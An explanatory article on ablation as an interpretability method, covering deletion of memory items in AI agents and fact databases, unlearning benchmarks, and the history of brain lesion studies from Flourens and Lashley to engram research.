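# Interpretability by ablation: removing stored memory items to see which capabilities are lost, and its limits

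## What an ablation experiment is, and what counts as a memory item

Ablation means removing or disabling part of a system to see what changes. In artificial intelligence, researchers use it to learn what the parts of a program or neural network contribute to its performance. The part may be a processing component, such as the module of a speech system that turns sound into words, or something the system has stored, such as a note, a fact in a database, or an entry in a table. A memory item is a separately addressable unit of stored information, and a memory store is the collection of items from which a system retrieves.

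Suppose a medical practice runs a software assistant with five notes in its memory: the practice closes at 1 pm on Wednesdays; new patients need a double appointment; invoices carry the insurer's policy number; one of the doctors is away in August; and letters to patients avoid abbreviations. A tester gives the assistant four tasks, with twenty trials of each, then deletes the note about Wednesdays and runs the same trials again.

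| Task | Correct with all five notes | Correct without the Wednesday note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about opening hours | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Booking appointments | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Preparing invoices | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Writing letters to patients | 15 | 16 | −1 |

The last column holds the ablation effect: performance on a task with the item in place, minus performance without it. If S(M, t) is the score of system M on task t, and M∖i is the same system without item i, then

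$$E(i,t) = S(M,t) - S(M \setminus i,\,t)$$

The effect depends on both the item and the task, so deleting one item gives a separate effect for each task the tester included. The note on opening hours matters for bookings and for questions about opening hours, but not for invoices. Averaging the column gives 2.5, which could equally describe a note that helped a little with every task. The 4 for bookings also depends partly on which bookings the tester tried. Only a booking for a Wednesday afternoon can go wrong without this note, so a test with more Wednesday afternoons would have found a larger effect.

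The −1 is probably due to chance, and more trials would show whether it is. But an item can also harm performance, in which case its ablation effect really is negative. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left AI agents on a simulated island for thirty hours with text files as their memory. When the researchers later deleted a false belief an agent had written down, the agent performed better.

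The subtraction is meaningful only if the two systems differ in nothing but the item. This is harder to ensure when an assistant can write to its own memory, because it might learn the Wednesday closing time from the wording of one question and use it to answer the next. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark for forgetting in AI agents, addresses this by asking each question in a fresh session that contains only that question, and by writing no answer back to memory. Several of its metrics also count an item as correct only if a paired control question succeeded. Without such a check, a tester could mistake a fact the system never stored for one it lost.

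### Three claims that a loss may support

The fall from 19 to 12 could lead a reader to conclude that the assistant needs the note to answer questions about opening hours, that the note's function is to supply those hours, and that the note contains them. These three conclusions are easy to confuse in this example because all of them happen to be true.

The claim that the assistant needs its notes is the closest to what the experiment measures. It applies only to this assistant, in its present state, on this test. An assistant built without any notes might do better, since its designers might have had it consult the practice's website.

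Identifying the note's function takes more evidence than a drop in score. For example, the note might read "Wed: closes 13:00" and be the only place where the assistant sees the time format that the booking program expects. Without the note, the assistant would start entering "2 pm" where the program accepts only "14:00", and bookings would fail on every day of the week. The score might drop by the same 4, but the note's function in booking would have nothing to do with Wednesdays. The tester would find this out only by sorting the failed bookings by weekday.

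An assistant can also need an item that doesn't contain the answer. Suppose the note reads "for Wednesday hours, see the calendar file". Deleting it makes the assistant lose the same correct answers, even though the closing time was never in the note and is still in the calendar. A loss can therefore show that the assistant used an item to find information without showing that the item contained it.

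The distinction carries over to neural networks, where researchers cannot read the item directly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of methods for reverse-engineering such networks, describes ablation as a test of causal importance. It identifies the components that a behaviour requires, but not how those components interact. The survey also relays a criticism of interventions in general, that a changed response is not enough to establish that a component is meaningful. To study content, researchers use a separate method, the probe. They run many inputs through the network, record the internal numbers at some layer, and train a simple classifier to predict a property of the input from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds on inputs it has not seen, the numbers encode the property, though the network may not use it. Ablation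 can detect that use, but it does not show what the removed component encodes.

### Four kinds of memory

Most memory stores work by some form of lookup. A query is the question or internal signal that starts the lookup, and retrieval means fetching whatever matches it. The system compares the query with an item's key and, if they match, passes on the item's value. When a patient asks whether the practice is open on Wednesday afternoon, the key is "Wednesday closing time" and the value is "1 pm". How cleanly an experimenter can remove one item depends on how closely the memory fits this description.

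**Written notes** are the most like everyday memory aids. Cloos and colleagues use ordinary coding assistants whose working context resets every hour, so the assistants can only carry over what is in their files. One file logs events, and another holds knowledge, beliefs and reusable techniques. An experimenter can delete a passage from the second file without changing any other word, and anyone who can read the file can check the deletion.

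What counts as one item is less obvious. One agent's account of how to climb the island's highest point has ten numbered steps, with coordinates. It could count as one item or ten, depending on what the experimenter wants to learn, and deleting only the sixth step tests something different from deleting the whole route. Agents also write programs for acting on the island, and a program may still carry out a technique after the description of it is deleted. More generally, the information in a note may also be found outside it. *MemCut* (2026), a benchmark of 456 invented secrets in the long-term memory of AI agents, tests deleting other conversational turns as well as the disclosure of a secret. When a language model chose ten further turns to delete, the secret could still be recovered from the remaining evidence at rates of 39 to 76 per cent. Some information never had its own item. *Can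 Agents Forget When Asked?* includes requests to forget things that nobody had stated in the dialogue, so there is no stored entry to remove.

In a fact database, every memory item has a fixed form. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, study a language model trained to store few facts in its parameters and look them up in a database instead. Each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as *Geri Halliwell – Famous For – Spice Girls*. The subject and relation form the key, and the object is the value. Before the model answers, a retrieval step selects relevant triplets and inserts them into its input, so the model never reads the whole database.

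An experimenter can delete database rows exactly and in large numbers, but one fact can occupy several rows under different names. Raeesi and Roed therefore list the standard form of a fact and every equivalent under an alias, delete the whole set, and check that no equivalent triplet remains. Their audit thus treats the fact, rather than the row, as the memory item. Retrieval also matches similar entries, so a query that used to find the deleted triplet may now return its nearest surviving neighbour. In that case, the experimenter has both removed a fact and changed what the model reads in its place.

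**Learned key-value tables** sit inside a neural network. Nobody writes their entries. Training sets them, and each key and each value is a list of numbers with no text attached. The query is a list of numbers too, which the network computes from whatever it is processing. In a common design the network scores the match between a query q and each key k by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It then turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and returns a blend of the values v in those proportions:

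$$a_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Each row has an address, so an experimenter can remove exactly one, but there is more than one way to remove it. Suppose a query gives three rows the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Taking out the first row before the network computes the shares raises the other two to about 0.67 and 0.33, and the output becomes a full-strength blend of the wrong values. Replacing the row's value with zeros leaves the other shares at 0.2 and 0.1, and the output becomes a weaker blend of the same two values. The later layers receive different signals in the two cases and may fail in different ways. The experimenter also can't read the deleted row here to see what was lost, and has to work out its meaning from its effects or from the queries that match it.

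**Ordinary network weights** are the numbers on the connections between a network's artificial neurons. Each weight multiplies the signal that passes along its connection. Training adjusts all the weights together, and they hold whatever the network has learned without an external store. They are not divided into rows of stored items, and in general no entry belongs to a single fact.

The usual method here is zeroing, in which the experimenter sets the output of a neuron or a larger component to zero and lets the network run on. Zeroing is easy to do, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that its results are often noisy and hard to interpret, because a value of zero may disrupt the network in a way that never occurs in normal operation. Many experimenters substitute an average value instead. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also describe polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts,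 mainly because a network has more features to represent than neurons to represent them with. An experimenter can thus address a neuron, but it does not correspond to one piece of information, such as a fact, which has no address of its own. Strictly, ordinary weights therefore contain no memory items until someone finds a way to isolate one.

A memory item can also be defined by what the system can do with it, and removed by training until the system no longer shows that ability. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ToolDelete, a method that makes a model respond to requests for certain software tools as a model without tools would. Deleting a fifth of the tools lowered the score on those tools from 75.7 to 28.7. The score on the remaining tools went from 73.1 to 73.3, and general performance from 24.1 to 23.1. The ablation effects are therefore 47.0,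 −0.2 and 1.0, so the loss was almost entirely confined to the deleted tools. However, the training may have altered weights throughout the network, and we cannot tell from the scores whether the skill is gone or the model has only learned not to show it.

### The origin of the term, and two uses of the method

The word "ablation" comes from surgery and physiology, where it means cutting away tissue. Pierre Flourens and other nineteenth-century physiologists removed parts of animals' brains to learn what those parts did. Allen Newell brought the term into artificial intelligence in a 1975 tutorial on speech understanding systems. Engineers had designed every component of such a system but still could not say how much each one added to overall performance. Removing components one at a time was a way to measure this.

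Newell's method requires the system to degrade gracefully, that is, to keep working in some fashion when a part is missing. If every score drops to zero, the experimenter learns only that the system needs the part to run. Memory stores meet this condition fairly well, since an assistant that loses one of its five notes keeps working. A network with a large component set to zero may not, and when every task suffers about equally, it is often a sign that the intervention broke something general.

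Like Newell, Paxton was interested in how to build systems. In *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control* (1976), he varied four either-or choices in the control of a speech system, including whether to map words all at once or only as the system called for them, and whether to use context checks in setting priorities. He ran each of the sixteen combinations on 60 simulated utterances. This let him see interactions as well as separate effects, since a context check might help under one strategy but not another.

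This kind of ablation justifies a design by testing whether a component improves the score enough to be worth keeping. If removing it doesn't lower the score, it can be dropped. Interpretive ablation instead asks what a given part does in a system that has already been built or trained. Here, how the effect varies across tasks matters more than the total score, and finding no effect is much harder to interpret, because another item may have compensated for the missing one. Cloos and colleagues do both. To test whether experience was worth having, they compare agents that have spent thirty hours on the island with inexperienced ones on four measurable goals, such as building as tall a tower as possible in a fixed time. They then delete the entries on a single technique and find that performance drops selectively on the task that requires it, which is evidence about what those entries do.

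Much of the recent evidence about memory items comes from researchers with a different aim from either of these. *MemCut*, *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* and the audit by Raeesi and Roed all test whether deletion makes a system forget, which is what someone who wants their personal data erased would hope for. A correct answer after the deletion is a failure for that purpose, but it is informative for interpretation because it means that the deleted item was not the only way to get the information.

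## What brain lesions can and cannot show about function

Physiologists drew conclusions about brain function from ablation long before computer programs existed. Their work was harder than deleting stored memory items because a brain has no list of items, a surgeon can't restore removed tissue, and an animal can't report what it has lost. Most of the difficulties in interpreting the effects of ablation first came up in this work, as did the main precautions against them.

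### Flourens and the parts of a bird's brain

In the early 1820s Flourens cut away the brains of living birds in thin slices and watched what the birds could still do. *Medical and Physical Intelligence*, a news column in a medical journal of 1823, describes a pigeon that lost its cerebellum, at the back of the brain. After the first slice the bird was a little weak and hesitant. With the middle layers gone it staggered as if drunk, and in the end it could not hold any position. It still saw and heard well. Another pigeon lost both cerebral lobes, the large upper part of the brain, and kept its balance perfectly. It walked when pushed and flew when thrown into the air, but it was blind, gave no sign of memory or will, and never moved unless something disturbed it.

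Flourens concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement and that the cerebral lobes are the only seat of sensation, memory, judgement and will. A committee of French scientists, with the naturalist Georges Cuvier as its reporter, accepted much of this but thought he had overstated the case about sensation. A bird without its cerebral lobes that rights itself when laid on its back, and struggles when held, behaves as if it feels something, though perhaps it forgets the touch at once.

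Flourens's *Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System* describes a hen he kept alive for six months without cerebral lobes. She healed and grew fat because he fed her by hand. After three days without food, she stood under a heap of corn and did not eat, and she swallowed pebbles as readily as grain. To test whether blindness could explain this, he blinded another hen by removing the tubercula quadrigemina, small swellings deeper in the brain. That hen found her food, remembered feeding time and rejected bad grain. He then put four pigeons in a room full of food. The two without cerebral lobes starved, while the two without the swellings ate.

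The second operation was a good control because it caused the same blindness without the same helplessness. But it did not answer Cuvier, since a hen that feels nothing and a hen that keeps no memory of what she feels would both starve even with corn nearby.

Flourens also argued that all the mental faculties share one seat. Whether he shaved the lobes from the front, the back or the top, sight, hearing and the other faculties weakened and disappeared together. They also returned together. One pigeon lost them all when he removed the middle of both lobes, and recovered them all in about six days. However, he recorded that the lobes swelled enormously after this operation, and that the swelling had nearly gone by the third day, when the recovery began. Swelling in tissue he had not cut may therefore have caused some of the loss. His translator of 1831 similarly suspected that the shock of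 such severe wounds could account for the gradual loss. The translator also doubted that anyone could tell which faculties a mutilated chicken still had.

### Lashley's search for the memory trace

A century later, the American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to find where the brain stores a particular memory. He trained rats to run a maze, removed part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and counted the errors they made afterwards. If the habit depended on a few specialised connections, some small lesion should have abolished it.

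In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) reports that small lesions had no effect or a brief one. With larger lesions, the loss of memory was proportional to the amount of tissue removed and, within wide limits, did not depend on its location. Cutting connections had even less effect than removing tissue. The most capable rat he had studied was one whose cortex and underlying fibres he had divided along the whole length of each hemisphere. The maze habit was also not a fixed series of movements, since a rat with an injured cerebellum might roll through the maze and still take the correct path.

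Mass action is the finding that performance falls with the total amount of tissue lost, and equipotentiality is the idea that one part of the cortex can serve as well as another. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) recounts that by 1950 Lashley had concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex and are not isolated connections between inputs and outputs. He had failed to find the memory trace, and W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes his humorous remark that the evidence sometimes made him feel learning was simply impossible.

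*Localization of Memory Traces* gives another explanation, from the psychologist Walter Hunter, that a larger removal also takes away more sensory information. A rat that can't see or feel its way will do badly in a maze even if it remembers the route. Pickett (1952), who worked under Hunter, adds that nobody had shown that the maze habit was independent of the senses.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a rat finds its way by sight, hearing, touch and smell, each handled by a different quarter of its cortex, and makes five more errors for each sense it loses. Removing any one quarter would then add five errors, and removing any two would add ten. These results would match Lashley's pattern exactly, even though each quarter has a different function.

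In a later experiment, Lashley trained rats that were already blind, then removed their visual cortex, and they still lost the maze habit. Since these rats had no sight to lose, the visual cortex must have contributed something else. That doesn't show that it stored the memory of the maze, and *Localization of Memory Traces* describes the issue as unresolved for complex mazes. Lashley's work does show that no small area he removed was indispensable for this habit, which is a narrower claim than his theory.

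### Patient H.M.

The best-known evidence that location does matter came from an operation on Henry Molaison, long known in the literature only as H.M., who had severe epilepsy that drugs did not control. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville tried to treat it by removing tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, which lie behind the temples. According to *Cerebral localization of higher functions*, he took out the front two thirds of the hippocampus, the neighbouring cortex, and two structures in front of it, the uncus and the amygdala.

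The operation reduced the seizures but left Molaison unable to form lasting memories of new events. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* gives examples: he did not recognise the hospital staff, could not find his way to the bathroom, and had forgotten that a favourite uncle had died three years earlier. Yet his early memories seemed normal, and the psychologist Brenda Milner found no deficit in his perception or reasoning. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds. He could also learn new motor skills.

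Scoville and Milner's 1957 paper covered ten patients, which made it stronger evidence than a single patient with a long history of epilepsy would be. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* notes that all eight of the patients with hippocampal removals on both sides had a severe memory deficit of a similar type. Scoville and Milner also observed that removing only the uncus and amygdala did not seem to impair memory, which suggested that the deficit came from damage to the hippocampus and the tissue around it.

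Molaison mainly lost the ability to form new memories. He kept most of what he had learned before the operation, so the missing tissue can't have been the only place that held it. Describing the case as the removal of a memory store is therefore wrong. In the software assistant with five notes, the corresponding damage would be to the command that saves a note, and a test on the old notes would hardly show it.

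Researchers soon tried to reproduce the syndrome in monkeys and rats, but according to *Memory, modelling and Marr* they mostly failed, because animals with hippocampal damage went on learning. The choice of task probably explains much of this, since Molaison could also learn through repetition, and animals can learn many laboratory tasks that way. Ablation shows no effect on a test that doesn't need the missing function, even if that function is important for other tasks.

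### Single and double dissociation

Molaison's results are an example of a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. A single dissociation does not prove that separate systems carry out the two tasks, because one task may simply be harder. Remembering a list after half an hour is harder than repeating it at once, so a person whose brain works less well overall might fail at the first and manage the second.

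For example, suppose that reading and understanding speech both use the same limited mental resource. A healthy person has 100 units of it, the reading test requires 80, and the speech test requires 40. After an injury that leaves 60 units, the person fails the reading test but passes the speech test. The scores show a perfect single dissociation, although there is only one system to damage.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term double dissociation in 1955 for a stronger pattern. It needs damage at another site with the opposite result, as in these invented scores out of 100:

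| | Reading | Understanding speech |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 96 | 97 |
| Damage at site A | 52 | 95 |
| Damage at site B | 94 | 58 |

Damage at A has an ablation effect of 44 on reading and 2 on speech. For damage at B the effects are 2 and 39. Differences in difficulty can no longer explain the scores. Let r be the amount of the resource that each injury leaves, and let p₁(r) and p₂(r) be the scores on reading and speech, neither of which ever falls when r grows. Then the table gives

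$$p_1(r_A) < p_1(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A < r_B, \qquad p_2(r_A) > p_2(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A > r_B$$

They can't both be true, so the injuries must differ in more than severity. The argument assumes that the scores are reliable and that losing more of the resource never improves performance.

Real patients do show this pattern. *Lexical is as lexical does* cites people with damage to the rear underside of the left hemisphere who have trouble reading but understand speech. Others, with damage around the groove between the temporal lobe and the lobes above it, understand speech poorly but can still read fairly well. For memory, the counterpart to Molaison was K.F., a patient Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described in 1970. He could repeat only a digit or two immediately after hearing them, yet his long-term learning was normal. A general weakness that shows up on harder tests cannot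 explain both men's deficits.

The pattern in the table rules out a single shared resource, but it does not establish that site A is a reading module, a self-contained part whose job is reading. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* points out that the classical use of double dissociation presupposes a mind made of modules, an assumption that has drawn extensive criticism. A double dissociation also does not prove whichever theory remains, as *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* argues in a dispute over whether concepts depend on the brain's sensory and motor systems. Some patients lose the ability to move but keep their concepts of actions, and others show the reverse. Even if this pattern refuted one theory, the rival theory would still need evidence of its own.

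### The radio, the reading network and the microprocessor

The psychologist Richard Gregory made the best-known objection to reading functions off symptoms. Take a resistor out of a radio and the set may start to howl. Someone might then reason as follows:

1. With the resistor in place, the radio does not howl.
2. Without it, the radio howls.
3. The function of a part is to prevent whatever happens when the part is missing.
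4. So the resistor is a howl suppressor.

The observations are correct and show that the resistor makes a difference, but the third step is mistaken. The howl comes from the rest of the circuit, which is now running under conditions it was not built for, perhaps with an amplifier feeding back into itself. The resistor's function may be to set a voltage, and removing a different resistor might cause the same howl.

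Lesion researchers usually look for a lost ability rather than a strange new behaviour, but this only partly answers Gregory's objection. Removing a radio's power supply silences it, even though the power supply doesn't contain the music. A better defence is that an engineer with a circuit diagram could use the howl to narrow down which parts of the circuit interact. Gregory's objection therefore counts against inferring a function from a symptom alone, but lesions can still be used to test a proposed mechanism.

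David Plaut's 1995 simulations bear on double dissociation. The argument for modules is that separate modules can produce a double dissociation and patients show one, so patients have separate modules. This inference holds only if nothing else can produce the pattern. Plaut examined a neural network that read forty words aloud by way of their meanings. Half the words were concrete and half abstract, and the concrete ones had many more features of meaning. One set of connections led from letters to meanings, and another, the clean-up connections, pulled a roughly correct meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned.

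Damage to the connections between letters and meanings impaired abstract words more, because the richer meanings of concrete words gave the clean-up connections more information to use. Severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more, because the network had come to rely on those connections for concrete words. Together the two kinds of damage produced a double dissociation, even though no part of the network was reserved for concrete or abstract words. Plaut also compared many random lesions of equal size. Their effects varied enough that a theory based on one patient could depend on where the damage happened to fall.

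Specialisation of this kind can arise in training without anyone designing it. *Do You Read How I Read?* describes another reading network with two routes from spelling to sound, one through meaning and one direct. During training, the direct route came to specialise in common and regularly spelled words. When researchers weakened the route through meaning, the network made mistakes like those of some patients, such as reading "pint" to rhyme with "mint".

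Some researchers still defend the view that Plaut attacked. *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?* argues from patients with opposite losses, and from brain imaging, that abstract concepts involve an additional system, only partly separate from the one for concrete concepts. The double dissociation in Plaut's network also reflected a real difference in how the damaged connections worked. It would have been correct to infer that the network had two functionally different parts, but wrong to name each part after the words most affected by damage to it.

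Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a device whose workings engineers know completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor found in early home computers and an Atari games console. The behaviours they studied were three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

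| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Some of the 186 transistors were necessary for *Donkey Kong* and for neither of the other games, but none of them is specialised for *Donkey Kong*. They belong to circuits that do simple things such as adding two binary digits, and the games happen to use those circuits differently. The experiment shows that the game can't start without one of these transistors. It doesn't follow that a part necessary for only one of the tested tasks is specialised for that task. Adding a fourth game could have changed the count without changing the chip.

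Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own design. A game is a very broad behaviour, and they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as an addition. They also accept that removing something larger, like the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who tests a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with a faulty picture share damage to the video card. She correctly maps which parts are necessary but still doesn't know how a computer works. A lesion can thus locate a function when the tester has chosen both the part and the task at the right scale, but in a brain that scale is hard to know beforehand.

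The comparison is also limited because Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on instead of removing it. A transistor stuck on can send a wrong signal, while a missing one would send none, so some of the 1,946 transistors that stopped at least one game may have done so by interfering with the rest of the chip.

### Removing the cells that hold one memory

Lashley could not tell which cells a memory used. In 2009, Jin-Hee Han and colleagues avoided this problem by influencing which cells would be used before the animal learned. They worked on the lateral amygdala, a region that mice need to learn that a tone predicts an electric shock. Neurons there with extra CREB, a protein involved in memory formation, are more likely than their neighbours to take part in a new fear memory. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* reports that they are about three times as likely to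 do so in ordinary mice.

*Catching the engram* describes how the researchers used a virus to give some neurons extra CREB and an enzyme that made them vulnerable to diphtheria toxin. After the mice had learned to fear the tone, the researchers injected the toxin, which killed only those neurons. When the tone sounded again, the mice no longer showed the fear they had learned.

In one comparison group, the virus carried the enzyme without the extra CREB, so the toxin killed a similar share of lateral amygdala neurons, but these had no special tendency to join the memory. Those mice remembered the tone, as did mice that had the extra CREB but received no toxin. Losing some cells or having the virus therefore can't explain the forgetting. The affected mice could also learn to fear again, which makes a general failure of the amygdala unlikely. This is much closer to deleting a note than anything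 Flourens or Lashley could do, because the researchers made certain neurons more likely to join the memory and then killed those neurons.

Han's group concluded that they had probably erased the memory, since the loss lasted. In a related experiment, Yu Zhou and colleagues silenced CREB-rich neurons with a drug that wears off. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* reports that recall was worse while the drug acted and normal in tests without it, so the memory had survived even when the mice could not fully use it. Dead cells can't be switched back on, so killing them leaves open whether the rest of the trace is still there but can't be reached. Researchers have since revived some memories that seemed lost to amnesia. Han's experiment does show that the mice needed these particular cells to express this memory.

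### When removal disturbs the tissue that remains

Even when experimenters choose cells carefully, the effect can spread beyond the site of the intervention. This was especially true of older surgical methods. *A robust role for motor cortex* notes that cutting or suction can also destroy nerve fibres that only pass through the area, so a deficit may result from disrupting the distant regions those fibres connect. Some injected toxins kill the cells and spare the passing fibres. Reversible methods, such as drugs and light, seemed better still, because each animal can be compared with itself before and after.

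Timothy Otchy and colleagues showed in 2015 that temporarily inactivating a brain area and permanently destroying it can give conflicting evidence about what the area does. They trained rats to press a lever in a precisely timed pattern. Suddenly inactivating the motor cortex badly disrupted this skill, but rats whose motor cortex was permanently destroyed recovered it without retraining. The researchers found the same conflict in songbirds. Silencing a small region called Nif badly degraded the bird's learned song, but after permanent destruction of Nif the song recovered within days.

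If the song returns without Nif, the bird doesn't need Nif to sing it. Silencing Nif impaired the song at first because it disrupted HVC, a region that receives signals from Nif and helps control singing. Poole, Markowitz and Gardner (2012), in *The Song Must Go On*, had cut through HVC itself and found that the song became slower and its sounds more variable. Otchy's group found that the sudden loss of input from Nif disturbed activity in HVC, even though HVC was intact. The song recovered over the following days as HVC adjusted to its reduced input.

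According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, an animal may recover from a permanent lesion either because the area was never directly involved or because another area took over. Recovery therefore doesn't show that the area is unimportant, and permanent lesions aren't necessarily the more trustworthy method. For example, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two areas of a monkey's brain, can each drive rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* reports that an animal that loses either one has only temporary difficulties, while one that loses both has lasting ones. Either area alone would look dispensable if the animal were tested only after it recovered.

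The replacement can also be very fast. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on mice that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. The researchers marked the 6 per cent of cells in one part of the hippocampus that were active when the mice were in that place, and later switched them off with light. Previously silent cells became active, and the preference eventually disappeared. Testing behaviour before and after would reveal the lost preference but not the newly active cells. An experimenter has to record from the remaining tissue to find such changes, as Otchy's group did with HVC.

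## Deleting notes and facts from a readable memory

When a memory consists of text, an experimenter can read an item before deleting it, put it back afterwards, and run the same system with and without it as often as needed. Flourens had to guess what a hen had lost when he removed its cerebral lobes. Han's group knew which cells they had killed but could not read anything in them.

### What the island agents learned by writing

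Cloos and colleagues ran their island agents on a commercial language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and never changed its weights, so the agents could learn only through their files. At each hourly restart, the researchers reset the island and gave the agent its whole file of knowledge and techniques, plus a one-line summary of every event it had logged.

Wiping an experienced agent's notes makes it the same as an inexperienced agent, which allows an unusually clean comparison. Damaging part of a brain or a trained network differs from never having had that part, because the rest has adapted to it.

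The researchers gave thirteen experienced agents and thirteen inexperienced ones an hour on each of four goals:

- build as many five-block towers as possible
- get as many objects as possible onto the Spire, the highest point on the island
- build the tallest single column of blocks
- throw a block onto the Spire as fast as possible without climbing onto any platform

Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the inexperienced agents. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the inexperienced agents. More than half of the inexperienced agents never landed a throw there, while only three of the experienced agents failed to land one. The notes made little difference to the height of the tallest column, and two experienced agents built only four blocks high, lower than any inexperienced agent.

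### Erasing one technique

The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers of five. To build a third, an agent has to throw the island's only rock hard enough that the impact creates new blocks. Almost all the agents had discovered this and written it down. Cloos and colleagues chose one of them, Agent 2, and erased every mention of the technique from its two memory files. They then ran the intact agent and the edited copy five times each on every goal, for a total of 40 runs of one hour each for this one deletion.

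The median number of towers fell from six to two, while results on the other three goals did not change significantly. The edited agent could still stack blocks, but it ran out after two towers, which is all the original blocks allow. Eleven of the thirteen inexperienced agents got no further. A reader of the notes would therefore have predicted this loss.

It could also have rediscovered the technique during the test. One inexperienced agent built two towers, declared this the maximum possible with twelve blocks, and went exploring. It moved the rock, noticed that a new block had appeared, threw the rock several times to check, and then built five towers. With a longer test, more of the edited copies would probably have done the same, and the measured effect of the deletion would have shrunk, because part of the notes' benefit to Agent 2 was a head start.

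The second deletion removed a trick that the researchers had not known about. A block thrown straight up from the ground falls short of the Spire even at full speed. But if an agent throws it in the middle of a jump, the block keeps the agent's upward speed and flies much higher. The AI system that wrote the island's code had added this rule without being asked, and several agents found it. After the researchers erased the trick from Agent 1's files, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

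However, the edited Agent 1 got more objects onto the Spire than the intact one. Cloos and colleagues suggest that without the trick it went back to carrying blocks up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. The notes therefore had a positive ablation effect on one goal and a negative one on another.

In one agent, deleting the rock technique impaired tower building but not the throw. In another agent with a different history, deleting the jumping technique impaired the throw, and the researchers report no loss in tower building. This resembles a double dissociation, but making each deletion separately in the same agent would be stronger evidence, and it would be easy with text files.

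There is also reason for caution because the researchers selected the three agents whose notes they edited and, as they point out, five runs of one agent are not five independently acquired memories. The experiment shows that Agent 2 relied on its notes about the rock, but not how much another agent with similar notes would lose.

Five intact runs and five edited ones are also weak evidence that a deletion left the other goals untouched. The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, which here amounts to comparing each intact run with each edited one. The difference counts as significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if no more than two of these 25 comparisons go against the trend, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss.

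They also describe no control in which they deleted unrelated text to see whether editing the files does harm by itself. But general damage should have lowered most scores, and it would not explain why Agent 1 improved at placing objects.

### Finding every mention

The account lists the techniques and the files but does not explain how the researchers found the mentions. A search for descriptions of the technique could miss indirect evidence of it. For example, one agent spelled its name on the ground with thirty-one blocks, some made by throwing the rock. If its log recorded only the number, a careful reader could still work out that twelve is not the limit. Such hints, like any surviving programs that use the technique, would help the edited copy and make the notes seem less important than they were. Agent 2's fall to exactly two towers suggests that little of use was left in its case.

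*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) examines this problem in assistants that users ask to forget something. In one eight-message conversation, the user mentions living in Paris and the assistant acknowledges it. Two later replies use this information, so deleting the first two messages still leaves enough to infer where the user lives.

The proposed solution is to record which messages the model had in its context when it wrote each reply. Let C(m) be the set of replies written with message m in the context. The messages to delete along with m are then

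$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' \in C(m)} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

The definition is recursive, so it also covers replies that received the information indirectly, through other replies. If the assistant saw only the relevant earlier messages each time, deleting the first message about Paris removes messages 1, 2, 4 and 8 and leaves the other four.

This strict rule suits someone who wants to remove private information, but it can be a poor basis for an ablation experiment. The island agents had their whole knowledge file in context every hour, so every note Agent 2 wrote after recording the rock technique would depend on it, even if the note had nothing to do with rocks. Deleting all of those notes would remove most of what the agent later learned, and nobody could tell which loss came from the technique. Ohrimenko notes the same problem in an assistant that always sees the latest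 exchange, and therefore gives the model only a few relevant messages at a time.

An experimenter who deletes only the passages that match a useful piece of knowledge may underestimate its contribution, but deleting everything derived from it will probably lead to an overestimate. Trying both would give at least a rough range.

### A fact database in three states

Equivalent entries are easier to find in a database, where every fact has the same form. Raeesi and Roed use this to investigate where a model's correct answers come from after a deletion. They keep the 382-million-parameter model fixed and change what it can look up.

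In the state they call FULL, the database is intact. In DEL-ON, they have deleted the fact under all its listed aliases, but the model can still consult the rest of the database. In DEL-OFF, they have deleted the same entries and also disabled retrieval. If a fact f has the object o, and Y(f, c) is the model's answer in state c, they define

$$L(f) = \mathbf{1}[Y(f,\text{DEL-OFF}) = o]$$

$$R(f) = \mathbf{1}[Y(f,\text{DEL-ON}) = o \ \text{ and } \ Y(f,\text{DEL-OFF}) \neq o]$$

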